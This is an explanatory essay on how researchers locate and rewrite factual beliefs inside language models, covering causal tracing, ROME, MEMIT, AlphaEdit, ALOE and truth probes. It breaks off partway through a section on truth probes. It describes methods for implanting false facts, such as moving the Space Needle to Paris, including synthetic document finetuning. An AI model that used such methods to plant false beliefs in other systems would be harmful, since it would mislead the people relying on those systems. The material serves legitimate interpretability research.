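# Locating and editing a language model's beliefs, and what it shows about content and mechanism

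## What finding and changing a belief in a network would mean

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get many facts right that nobody entered individually. By learning to predict text, a model becomes able to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Since about 2020, researchers in a field called model editing or knowledge editing have tried to find single facts like this inside a trained network and change them without altering the rest of the network's behaviour. Some want to correct errors or update an ageing model without retraining it. Others want to know how a network holds what it has learned, and they treat an edit as an experiment on that question.

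In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After the Space Needle prompt, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researchers added random noise to the model's encoding of the landmark's name, the probability fell to 0.001, so the answer depends on the landmark and not just on which cities tend to follow "the city of". Making the model answer "Paris" instead is fairly easy, but it is harder to say what changing only this fact would mean, including whether the Space Needle's country and its distance from the Eiffel Tower should change too.

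The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) describes two ways beliefs might be organized. They might resemble sentences on a list, where someone can rewrite one and the others stay the same until the thinker works out the consequences. Or they might resemble a map, where moving a mountain north immediately changes its distance from the coast, so changing one belief also changes others.

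### Content, vehicle and mechanism

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle. The content of a belief is the way it represents the world as being (here, that the Space Needle is in Seattle). The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content. On a paper map the vehicle is ink; in a neural network it might be a set of weights or a pattern of activity. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, stresses that a representation has its effects through its vehicle. So an editor can change a belief's content only by altering its vehicle, and the alteration may not produce the intended content.

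Egan's example is an adding machine. One physical state stands for 2, another for 3, and together they cause the machine to enter a state that stands for 5. Replacing the state that stands for 2 with one that stands for 4 changes one content, and the machine still adds, arriving at 7. Bending a gear may make every sum come out wrong. The gears belong to the mechanism, meaning the general machinery that stores, recalls and uses many contents at once. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, philosophers of science often use "mechanism" more broadly, for any set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. In that sense, even the recall of one fact has a mechanism. The narrower sense is the useful one for editing, because it identifies what an edit should leave unchanged.

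A drug trial illustrates the difference. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020), healthy young men learned lists of 72 words, once after a placebo and once after 20 mg of the stimulant methylphenidate. A day later they recalled about 14 words from the placebo session and about 21 from the drug session. The trial was a small pilot, and the gain on a second set of words, which the men heard instead of read, was not significant after statistical correction. The tablet contained no information about any particular word, so if the effect is real, the drug changed a capacity, and the men recalled more words as a result.

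Training a language model on thousands of worked mathematics problems is a general change, since it affects how the model handles problems it has never seen. An edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris should be narrow, changing that one answer and perhaps whatever follows from it, while the model recalls and reasons as well as before. Real edits are not always this narrow. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that as updates accumulate, they may erode abilities the model already had, including mathematical reasoning.

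### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this type of network part by part. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; GPT-J splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. GPT-J has 28 layers and "The Space Needle is in the city of" has nine tokens, so the prompt produces 252 hidden states, not counting the initial vectors. Any of them might carry information about Seattle.

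Each layer works by addition. For token *i* at layer *l*,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the hidden state, *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* that of the MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer. Attention blends in information from the current token and earlier ones. Without it, the hidden states at the last word, "of", could not draw on "Needle" at all. The MLP works on each token's state separately. It multiplies the state by one matrix of weights, passes the results through a non-linear function, and multiplies them by a second matrix.

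Many researchers read those two multiplications as a lookup. Each unit in the middle of the MLP responds to some pattern in the incoming state (the key) and adds a fixed vector (the value) to the output, scaled by the strength of its response. On this reading, the MLP layers are the obvious place to look for facts, because an input pattern for "Space Needle" would produce an output related to Seattle. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It generates text by repeating this process one token at a time.

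The numbers in the matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever text the model processes. The hidden states and other values that the model computes afresh for each text are activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this to an old distinction between standing beliefs and active judgements. You believe that Paris is the capital of France even when you are asleep. In a network, a standing belief like this would lie in the weights, while an active judgement, such as the thought you have when somebody asks you for the capital, would lie in the activations.

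To define what they are looking for, editing researchers usually write a fact as a triple *(s, r, o)* of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). An edit replaces the object and keeps the other two. This form is convenient, but it captures less than a belief does. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, report that their edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, though most people would call them one belief. Chalmers also worries that a network might represent that the Space Needle is in Paris without believing it, because it is merely supposing so for the sake of argument, and a triple can't record that difference.

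### Three ways to intervene

In locate-then-edit methods, the researcher picks a weight matrix, typically in an MLP layer, calculates what change would make the subject's key return a new value, and applies it. The change is permanent and applies to every text the model processes afterwards. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, is the best-known example.

A second family of methods alters activations during a run and leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher can blank out a hidden state, replace it with one from a different run, or add a vector to it, which is called activation steering. Causal tracing also belongs here, though its purpose is diagnosis. It corrupts the input, then restores one hidden state at a time to see which ones bring "Seattle" back. These changes last only for the run unless the researcher applies them again.

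Researchers can also train the model further. They supply text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights in small steps until the model assigns that text a higher probability. The text may be a single sentence or, as in synthetic document finetuning, thousands of generated documents written as if the Space Needle stood in Paris.

Rewriting weights by calculation and altering activations both count as direct, because the researcher chooses which weights or activations to change and how. In training, the researcher chooses what to teach the network, but where the resulting changes occur depends on the optimiser. Methods such as KnowledgeEditor and MEND fall in between. They train a second network to predict changes to the first network's weights, without any prior theory of where the fact is stored.

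Typing "The Space Needle is in Paris" into the prompt is not an edit in any of these senses. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* that adding text to the input leaves the weights unchanged, so it does not affect answers to other inputs.

A calculated change to one matrix can tell us more about where a network stores a fact than training can. If the change alters only where the model says the Space Needle is, that is at least some evidence about the vehicle of the belief. Getting the same result by training shows that the network could learn the new fact, which few people doubted, but leaves open where it stores it.

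### How researchers score an edit

Nearly every editing paper reports three scores, under shifting names. For the change from Seattle to Paris they come to this:

| Score | Example prompt | Answer wanted after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target prompt (efficacy, rewrite, reliability) | The Space Needle is in the city of | Paris |
| Paraphrase (generalization) | The Space Needle is situated in | Paris |
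| Neighbourhood (specificity, locality) | Pike Place Market is in the city of | Seattle, as before |

A neighbour, in the strict sense, is a different subject for which the old object is still the true answer. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, each with two paraphrases and about ten neighbourhood prompts. They count an edit as successful on the target prompt or a paraphrase if the new object has become more probable than the old one, and on a neighbour if the old object remains more probable.

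That test is lenient. An edit passes if it leaves the new answer, "Paris", at a probability of 0.40 and the old answer, "Seattle", at 0.35. Hase and colleagues use a graded version, which divides the gain in the new answer's probability by the largest gain possible. If "Paris" started at 0.01, the same edit scores (0.40 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.39.

Each score means little without the others. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on each false fact, the new answer was more likely than the old one on the target prompt 100% of the time and on paraphrases 96.6% of the time. But the neighbourhood score was 10.3%, against 83.0% for the untouched model. In effect, the training had taught the model to give the new answer to almost any question of that form. In another of their tests, on the smaller GPT-2 XL, the edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. When KnowledgeEditor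 or MEND was used, the model also placed Robert Millikan, a physicist who was not part of the edit, in medicine.

The standard scores also have gaps. A neighbourhood prompt changes the subject and keeps the relation, so it cannot catch damage to other facts about the Space Needle itself, such as its height. The three scores don't test the consequences of an edit either. The 2021 paper by Hase and colleagues covers both gaps with an example. If an edit changes whether a model labels "A viper is a vertebrate" as true, it should also change the label for "A viper has a brain" but not for "A viper is venomous". Recent papers often report a fourth score, portability, which measures whether a model can use the new fact in further reasoning.

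### What would count as believing it

The same 2021 paper uses "belief" rather than "knowledge" because knowledge traditionally requires truth and justification. "Belief" suits editing research, since many test edits insert falsehoods. But philosophers disagree about what a belief is, which affects what an editor should look for.

Most philosophers of mind accept some version of representationalism, the view that believing something means having an inner representation with that content that plays a belief's usual role in reasoning and action. On this account, an inner representation carries the Space Needle belief, and someone who found that representation could in principle replace it.

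Dispositionalists think inner structure matters to belief only so far as it supports a pattern of actual and possible reactions. Schwitzgebel's example in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. To have that belief is to be disposed to go to the fridge if you want a beer and to be surprised if you find none. On this view, a model that believed the Space Needle was in Paris would have to plan trips and give directions accordingly, and an edit that changed only how it completed one sentence would fall far short of giving it that belief.

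Interpretationists, most prominently Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, tie belief to how an observer can interpret a system's behaviour. For Dennett, a system believes something if attributing the belief to it captures a pattern in its behaviour that other descriptions miss. This standard is generous, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions might count thermometers as having beliefs.

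It is also a standard that researchers can test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of many cases, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the prompts and used it to predict its answers to the rest. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. The test covers only yes-or-no unknowns. It finds something worth calling a belief without examining the network's internals, so it doesn't identify a place in the network to edit.

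Researchers who study editing hold four competing views of the Space Needle fact. On the storage view, the fact sits in particular weights, where a good enough method can find and rewrite it. On the state view, beliefs are in the hidden states of a running model, so they should be read or changed in the activations. Defenders of the learning view doubt that any such local change produces a belief. They think a model has to be taught the new claim through training that connects it to much else the model has learned. On the pattern view, there is no separate item to edit, because the same weights are involved in a great many facts at once. The storage and state views are both representationalist in spirit, and both can be partly right if weights hold the standing belief and activations hold the passing judgement. The pattern view is harder to combine with either of them.

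## The view that facts are stored in particular weights

The best-supported version of the storage view holds that a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle, is stored in the MLP layers around the middle of the network, in a form regular enough for a researcher to calculate the change that would replace it. The view does not require each fact to have its own weight or neuron. Most of the evidence dates from 2020 to 2022 and comes from models of at most 20 billion parameters. Newer systems have overtaken those models, but many current weight-editing methods still build on that evidence.

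### Keys and values in the MLP layers

MLP layers contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they have room for a large store of facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether these layers really work as a lookup. Leaving out constant terms, the calculation in one layer is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

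Here *x* is the incoming hidden state, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value of unit *i* (also called a neuron), and *f* sets negative matches between *x* and the key to zero.

The model in their experiment had 16 layers with 4,096 units each. For a random sample of 160 units, the researchers retrieved the 25 passages of training text that activated each unit most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. One unit in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Units in the lower layers generally responded to surface features, such as a final word, while those in the upper layers responded to topics.

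The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word matched the next word in the passage that most activated the unit. The words almost never matched in the lower ten layers, but the match rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. That rate is low, but random guessing would match only 0.0004% of the time.

Most of these patterns are not facts. A unit that detects "substitutes" at the end of a phrase doesn't hold information about the world the way a belief about Seattle does. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top word in the layer's total output was not the top word of any single unit. So the experiment is stronger evidence for how MLP layers work, by matching patterns and adding associated outputs, than for where any one fact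 is stored. This view of how they work has lasted, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still gives "a knowledge retrieval module" as one interpretation of the MLP layer.

### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) looked for facts in single units of models that fill in a blank in a sentence. It used gradients, which measure how sensitive the probability of the right answer is to each unit's activation, to find the few units that contribute most to a given fact. The model expressed the fact less strongly when the researchers suppressed those units and more strongly when they amplified them. The units also tended to activate on ordinary text that expressed the same fact.

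This is better evidence for storage than a list of matching passages, because the researchers intervened and the answer changed. But turning a unit up or down shows only that the unit contributes to recall. The paper describes its attempts to update and erase facts as preliminary case studies.

Meng and colleagues later tested the method as an editor on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by writing the vector for the new answer into the weights of the selected units. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% without any edit. The method was developed for a different type of model, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair. Still, a handful of neurons per fact looked like the wrong unit of storage, and Meng and colleagues took a different approach, first studying when the model recalls a fact during processing.

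### Tracing the Space Needle

Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on one prompt. In the clean run, GPT-J processes the Space Needle prompt normally, and the researcher records its activations.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds noise to the vectors for "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" before the first layer, which lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the usual spread of the model's token vectors, because weaker noise changed the output too little to be informative.

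The third run uses the same noise, but at a chosen token and layer the researcher replaces the corrupted activation with the one from the clean run, then lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the model answers "Seattle" again, that activation carried enough information to recover the answer despite the corrupted input.

Suppose that repairing the MLP outputs at "le" across several middle layers brought "Seattle" up to 0.6 (an invented figure). Hase and colleagues express such a result as a fraction of the probability that the noise removed:

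$$\frac{0.6 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.65$$

A score of 0 means the repair had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original probability. Repeating the third run for each token and layer produces a map of where the repairs work.

Meng and colleagues made such maps for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. For most, the model gave the right answer a lower probability than it gave the Space Needle's location. The average was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Repairs worked in two places. One was the last word of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Repairing a single hidden state there, around layer 15 of 48, raised the right answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half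 of the drop caused by the noise.

A hidden state adds up the contributions of earlier layers, so the researchers also repaired the MLP and attention contributions separately. At the last subject token, repairing MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and repairing attention outputs recovered 1.6. They repaired ten neighbouring layers at a time, because repairing one layer's MLP output generally had a negligible effect. The model therefore seems to build up the answer over several layers, which is a problem for anyone who expects to find a fact in one.

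Another experiment tested whether the middle MLPs process the subject or merely pass information along. The researchers repaired a hidden state at the last subject token while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Repairs in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while repairs in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead had no similar effect. So a clean early encoding of the subject's name has to pass through the middle MLPs before the model can produce the answer.

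Some individual cases differ from the averages. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi". In another case, no part of the subject's name seemed decisive, and the model apparently used the word "performing" in the prompt to guess that a musician played the piano. The model may not have stored this fact, even though it answered correctly.

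### How the model recalls a fact

Together these results suggest a pathway, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes in more detail. For the Space Needle, attention in the early layers would first gather the pieces of the name at its last token, because "le" alone could belong to many words. The MLPs in the next group of layers would respond to the assembled name by adding what the model has learned about the landmark, including its link with Seattle. Later, attention at the final word, "of", would extract the requested attribute and carry it to where the model makes its prediction.

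The timing in GPT-2 XL fits this order. Repairs to MLP outputs worked best around layer 17, at the end of the subject's name, and repairs to attention outputs worked best around layer 32, at the end of the prompt. In GPT-J, which has fewer layers, the important MLPs came earlier, in layers 3 to 8.

If the pathway is right, it separates content from mechanism. The same attention layers would gather names and extract attributes for any landmark, and the MLP weights would hold what is specific to the Space Needle. But the two may not be so fully separated. In GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also had a marked effect at the last subject token, and Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts there.

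Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold a given fact equally well, because other researchers had found that swapping the order of transformer layers changes behaviour surprisingly little. On this version of the storage view, the Space Needle fact is stored somewhere in the middle layers, and exactly which layer is partly an accident of training.

Causal tracing alone can't establish that facts are stored in particular weights, because it changes only activations. It shows where information about Seattle is available during a run. Meng and colleagues tested whether the weights at that point could store an association by trying to write a new one into them, using a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

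### Calculating a one-fact edit

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, *W*, as a linear associative memory, an idea that dates from 1972. The key *k* is the whole pattern of unit activations that the matrix receives, whereas in the key-value experiments each unit had its own key. The value is the vector *Wk* that the matrix returns.

Suppose that training has already found the matrix that best maps the existing keys (the columns of a matrix *K*) to their values (the columns of *V*), with the smallest total squared error. Then *W* satisfies

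$$WC = VK^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The matrix *C*, the covariance of the keys, records how much the existing keys use each direction. The researcher now wants a new matrix *Ŵ* that sends the Space Needle's key *k* to a new value *v* exactly, and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as it can. Minimising the squared error under that constraint gives

$$\hat{W}C = VK^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

where Λ is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of *C* leaves

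$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top$$

The requirement that *Ŵk* = *v* then determines Λ, and the full change to the matrix is

$$\hat{W} - W = \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The column *v* − *Wk* is the correction, the difference between the output the researcher wants and the matrix's current output. The row (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, divided by the denominator, determines how much of that correction each input receives. The product of one column and one row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

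A case with two dimensions shows what *C* does. Let *W* be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let *C* have 1 and 4 on its diagonal, as it would if the key (1, 0) had occurred once and the key (0, 1) four times. The edit should send *k* = (1, 1) to *v* = (3, 0). At present *W* returns (1, 1), so the correction is (2, −1). *C*⁻¹*k* is (1, 0.25), and its product with *k* is 1.25, which makes the row (0.8, 0.2). Then

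$$\hat{W} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1.6 & 0.4 \\ -0.8 & -0.2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2.6 & 0.4 \\ -0.8 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps (1, 1) to (3, 0), as intended. It maps the common key (0, 1), which used to map to itself, to (0.4, 0.8), a fairly small shift. The output for the rare key (1, 0) shifts four times as far, to (2.6, −0.8). Without *C*, the row would have been (0.5, 0.5) and both outputs would have shifted equally far. Counting the common key four times, the total squared disturbance is 4 with *C* and would have been 6.25 without it.

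The edit concerned one key, but it changed all four numbers in the matrix. This is why Meng and colleagues describe a memory as a rank-one slice of parameter space. On their account, a fact's location is a pattern across a whole matrix, and no single entry stands for Seattle.

In a real model, the researcher first has to obtain *C*, *k* and *v*. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from the activations that Wikipedia text produces. For *k*, they ran the model on the subject's name after 50 short random pieces of text and averaged the activations at the name's last token. For *v*, they used gradient descent, the method behind ordinary training, to search for an MLP output at that token that would make the model answer "Paris". A second term in the search objective kept the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the edit would not make the model describe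 the landmark as a different kind of thing.

The key does not depend on the relation, "is in the city of". The relation affects only *v*, so the edited matrix supplies the new value whenever the name produces a similar key, whatever follows the name in the prompt. The researcher calculates the change to the weights directly, but the target of that calculation is found by an optimiser that uses the rest of the network. ROME therefore relies on the model's existing mechanism for turning an internal vector into the word "Paris".

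### ROME's results on CounterFact

The models initially assign a lower probability to the false facts in CounterFact than to the true ones, which makes the false facts hard to insert. Meng and colleagues tested one edit at a time, on 7,500 facts for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. Each score is the percentage of prompts that passed a test comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers.

| Model and method | Target prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
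| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Several methods could make the model give the new answer to the original prompt, but ROME was the only one in the comparison that also did well on both paraphrases and neighbours. Fine-tuning with limited weight changes left the answers to most neighbours unchanged but produced the new answer for fewer than half of the paraphrases. With MEND, the model also gave the new answer to many neighbours.

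ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and to text the edited models wrote, which is evidence against at least the simplest version of the view that ROME only attaches a new word to a particular string of text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL continued "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie" by crediting him with the first vaccine, though the prompt had not asked about his field. The edits were weaker on paraphrases, where the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 63 percentage points on average, compared with 98 on the target prompt. Fifteen volunteers who compared generated passages found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

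In the most important experiment for the storage view, Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, with performance on paraphrases peaking at layer 18. Causal tracing had found its strongest effects near the same place, and Meng and colleagues concluded that they understood both where the model stores facts and how. However, they had compared averages over many facts. When Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer to edit.

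The results show that changing one matrix is enough to install a new association that survives rewording and leaves most neighbouring facts unchanged. They don't show that the old association was stored in that matrix. A change in layer 18 might replace the link with Seattle, or it might add a stronger signal for Paris that overrides a link stored elsewhere, and the CounterFact scores would look the same in both cases.

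### From one fact to thousands

Keeping a model up to date would require far more than one edit. When researchers used ROME to edit facts in GPT-J one after another, it worked well for ten facts and began to fail at about 32. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, ROME's scores on target prompts, paraphrases and neighbours were all about 50%, no better than choosing at random between the old and new answers.

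Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT, the method of the mass-editing paper, to handle such numbers. It calculates all the changes together. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys and the columns of *R* are the corrections they need, the change to one layer's matrix is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where *C*₀ again summarises the existing keys. ROME insists that the new key return exactly the new value, but, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, MEMIT relaxes that demand and minimises the combined error on new and old associations. In the two-dimensional case, with *C*₀ equal to the earlier *C*, the formula moves the output for (1, 1) only five-ninths of the way to its target, to about (2.1, 0.4), and in return disturbs the old keys less. A setting in the method controls how heavily the old associations count.

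MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, which keeps the change to each matrix small. Tracing had implicated layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J jointly, so the method first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. It changes layer 3 to supply about a sixth of the difference between that state and the current one, then runs the model again because the change affects the input to every later layer. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

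After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on target prompts, 88.6% on paraphrases and 73.7% on neighbours. The unedited model scored 83.5% on neighbours. The edited model's generated text was about as varied as before. Fine-tuning scored slightly higher on target prompts but only 46.9% on neighbours, and the text became badly repetitive. So six matrices could hold thousands of new associations while most of the existing ones survived, which is roughly what the storage view would predict. Some kinds of fact were harder to insert than others; for example, all the editing methods had trouble changing which sport an athlete plays.

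MEMIT still trades new facts off against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on a protected set of keys. They collected the keys that 100,000 Wikipedia facts produce at the layer and found the directions that those keys hardly use. A projection matrix *P* then strips any proposed change down to those directions. For a protected set *K*₀ this gives

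$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the protected keys return what they returned before.

In the two-dimensional case, suppose the researcher protects (0, 1). The change may then respond only to the first coordinate of a key, and to send (1, 1) to (3, 0) it has to be

$$\Delta P = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), whereas ROME shifted its output slightly. The unprotected key (1, 0) now receives the whole correction and returns (3, −1), which is further from its old output than it was under ROME. AlphaEdit's full formula also contains a term that penalizes large changes. In this small example, that term would halve the change, so the edit would fall short of its target.

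The method works only if the network has unused directions. If the researcher had also protected (1, 0), no change would have been possible. In real models almost no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treated directions as free if their use fell below a small threshold, which makes the protection approximate.

AlphaEdit was tested with 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, it scored 98.9% on target prompts and 94.2% on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65% on each. On GPT-J the two methods scored nearly the same on both measures. AlphaEdit's main purpose was to limit the damage that repeated edits do to a model's other abilities, but its results on neighbouring facts were mixed. On Llama 3 the neighbour score fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, a large loss, though smaller than the drop to 51.6% with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers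 the keys in the protected sample, and some of the neighbours' keys probably fell outside the directions that the sample covers.

### Editors in 2026

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each add a fixed matrix to the weights, so they cannot always change the output for one key without changing the outputs for others. In the two-dimensional case, the key (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the changes to the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must add up to the correction for (1, 1). Any matrix that changes the output for (1, 1) must therefore change at least one of the other two. ROME divides the correction between them in the proportions 0.8 and 0.2, while AlphaEdit gives all of it to one.

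Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, get around this with a gate. They distinguish the write, meaning the vector that carries the new fact, from the address, which determines the inputs that receive it. Their method leaves the original matrix *W* as it was and adds a second term for the edits:

$$F(h) = Wh + U g(h)$$

Each column of *U* is the write for one fact. The function *g* compares the direction of the incoming activation *h* with each fact's address and returns zero unless the match passes a threshold. Such a gate could open for (1, 1) but stay shut for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The researchers trained the addresses on paraphrases that should open the gate and on other questions about the same subject that should not, such as a question about a person's employer when the edit concerns their birthplace.

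Li and colleagues inserted between 839 and 1,301 facts into each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three sets of test questions, including CounterFact. They required the model to generate the exact answer, a stricter test than the older comparison of two probabilities. The edited models did so for 95.5 to 99.9% of the original requests, and 98.1 to 100% of their answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. AlphaEdit, the next best method overall, left only 33 to 58% of Llama 3.1's answers to unrelated questions unchanged.

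These results show that one MLP layer can hold more than a thousand new facts with very little spillover, and that researchers can train it to distinguish one question about a subject from another. They don't show where the original facts were stored, because ALOE doesn't change the weights that might have held them. It adds new storage alongside those weights, and the amount it needs grows with every edit.

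The new storage also responds to too few wordings. The models gave the new answer to only 22 to 47% of reworded questions. In a sample of 256 CounterFact edits on Llama 3.1, the gate for the relevant fact opened to an average of 0.86 out of 1 on the original request and 0.06 on rewordings. So the new fact was in the weights, but most rewordings did not activate it.

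## The view that beliefs are in the network's running state

Some of what a language model takes to be true can't be in its weights. After reading "I poured out the bottle", a capable model will treat the bottle as empty. Reading the sentence doesn't change its weights, so the information about this bottle must be in its hidden states. The state view extends this point to facts learned in training. On this view, the weights may help to produce the thought that the Space Needle is in Seattle, but the model reasons with a pattern of activity on each occasion, and researchers should read and edit the belief in that activity.

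### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier meant to detect, from a hidden state alone, whether the model treats a statement as true. To train one, a researcher runs the model on many statements without changing its weights, records the hidden state at a chosen token and layer for each, and looks for a direction that separates the states for true statements from those for false ones.

Normally the researcher has to label the training statements, which limits the method to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels by relying on a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one answering yes and the other no. It subtracts the average hidden state of all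 the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training adjusts it to minimise

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" scores 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, it scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is worse.

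Across five models and ten datasets, this method answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The gain over the outputs is modest. The method also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading scored higher.

A second test is more relevant to the state view. The researchers began the prompt with several wrongly answered questions to see whether the model would continue making mistakes. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA was 82.1% without the wrong answers and 83.8% with them, so the hidden states still separated right answers from wrong ones even though the outputs had become less reliable.

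Negation was a serious problem for the early probes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe their tests of the Burns method and of a labelled probe by Azaria and Mitchell. The labelled probe had been trained on sentences like "Penguins can fly", none of which contained "not". On a dataset of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once negated sentences were present, even when its training included some negated examples. The Burns method was also unreliable when negation changed the wording of a claim. Both probes had apparently detected something that merely accompanied truth in their training sentences.

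### Turning a true verdict into a false one

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tried to remove such coincidences. They wrote simple statements about city locations, number comparisons and Spanish words, along with their negations or opposites, and studied the open Llama 2 models.

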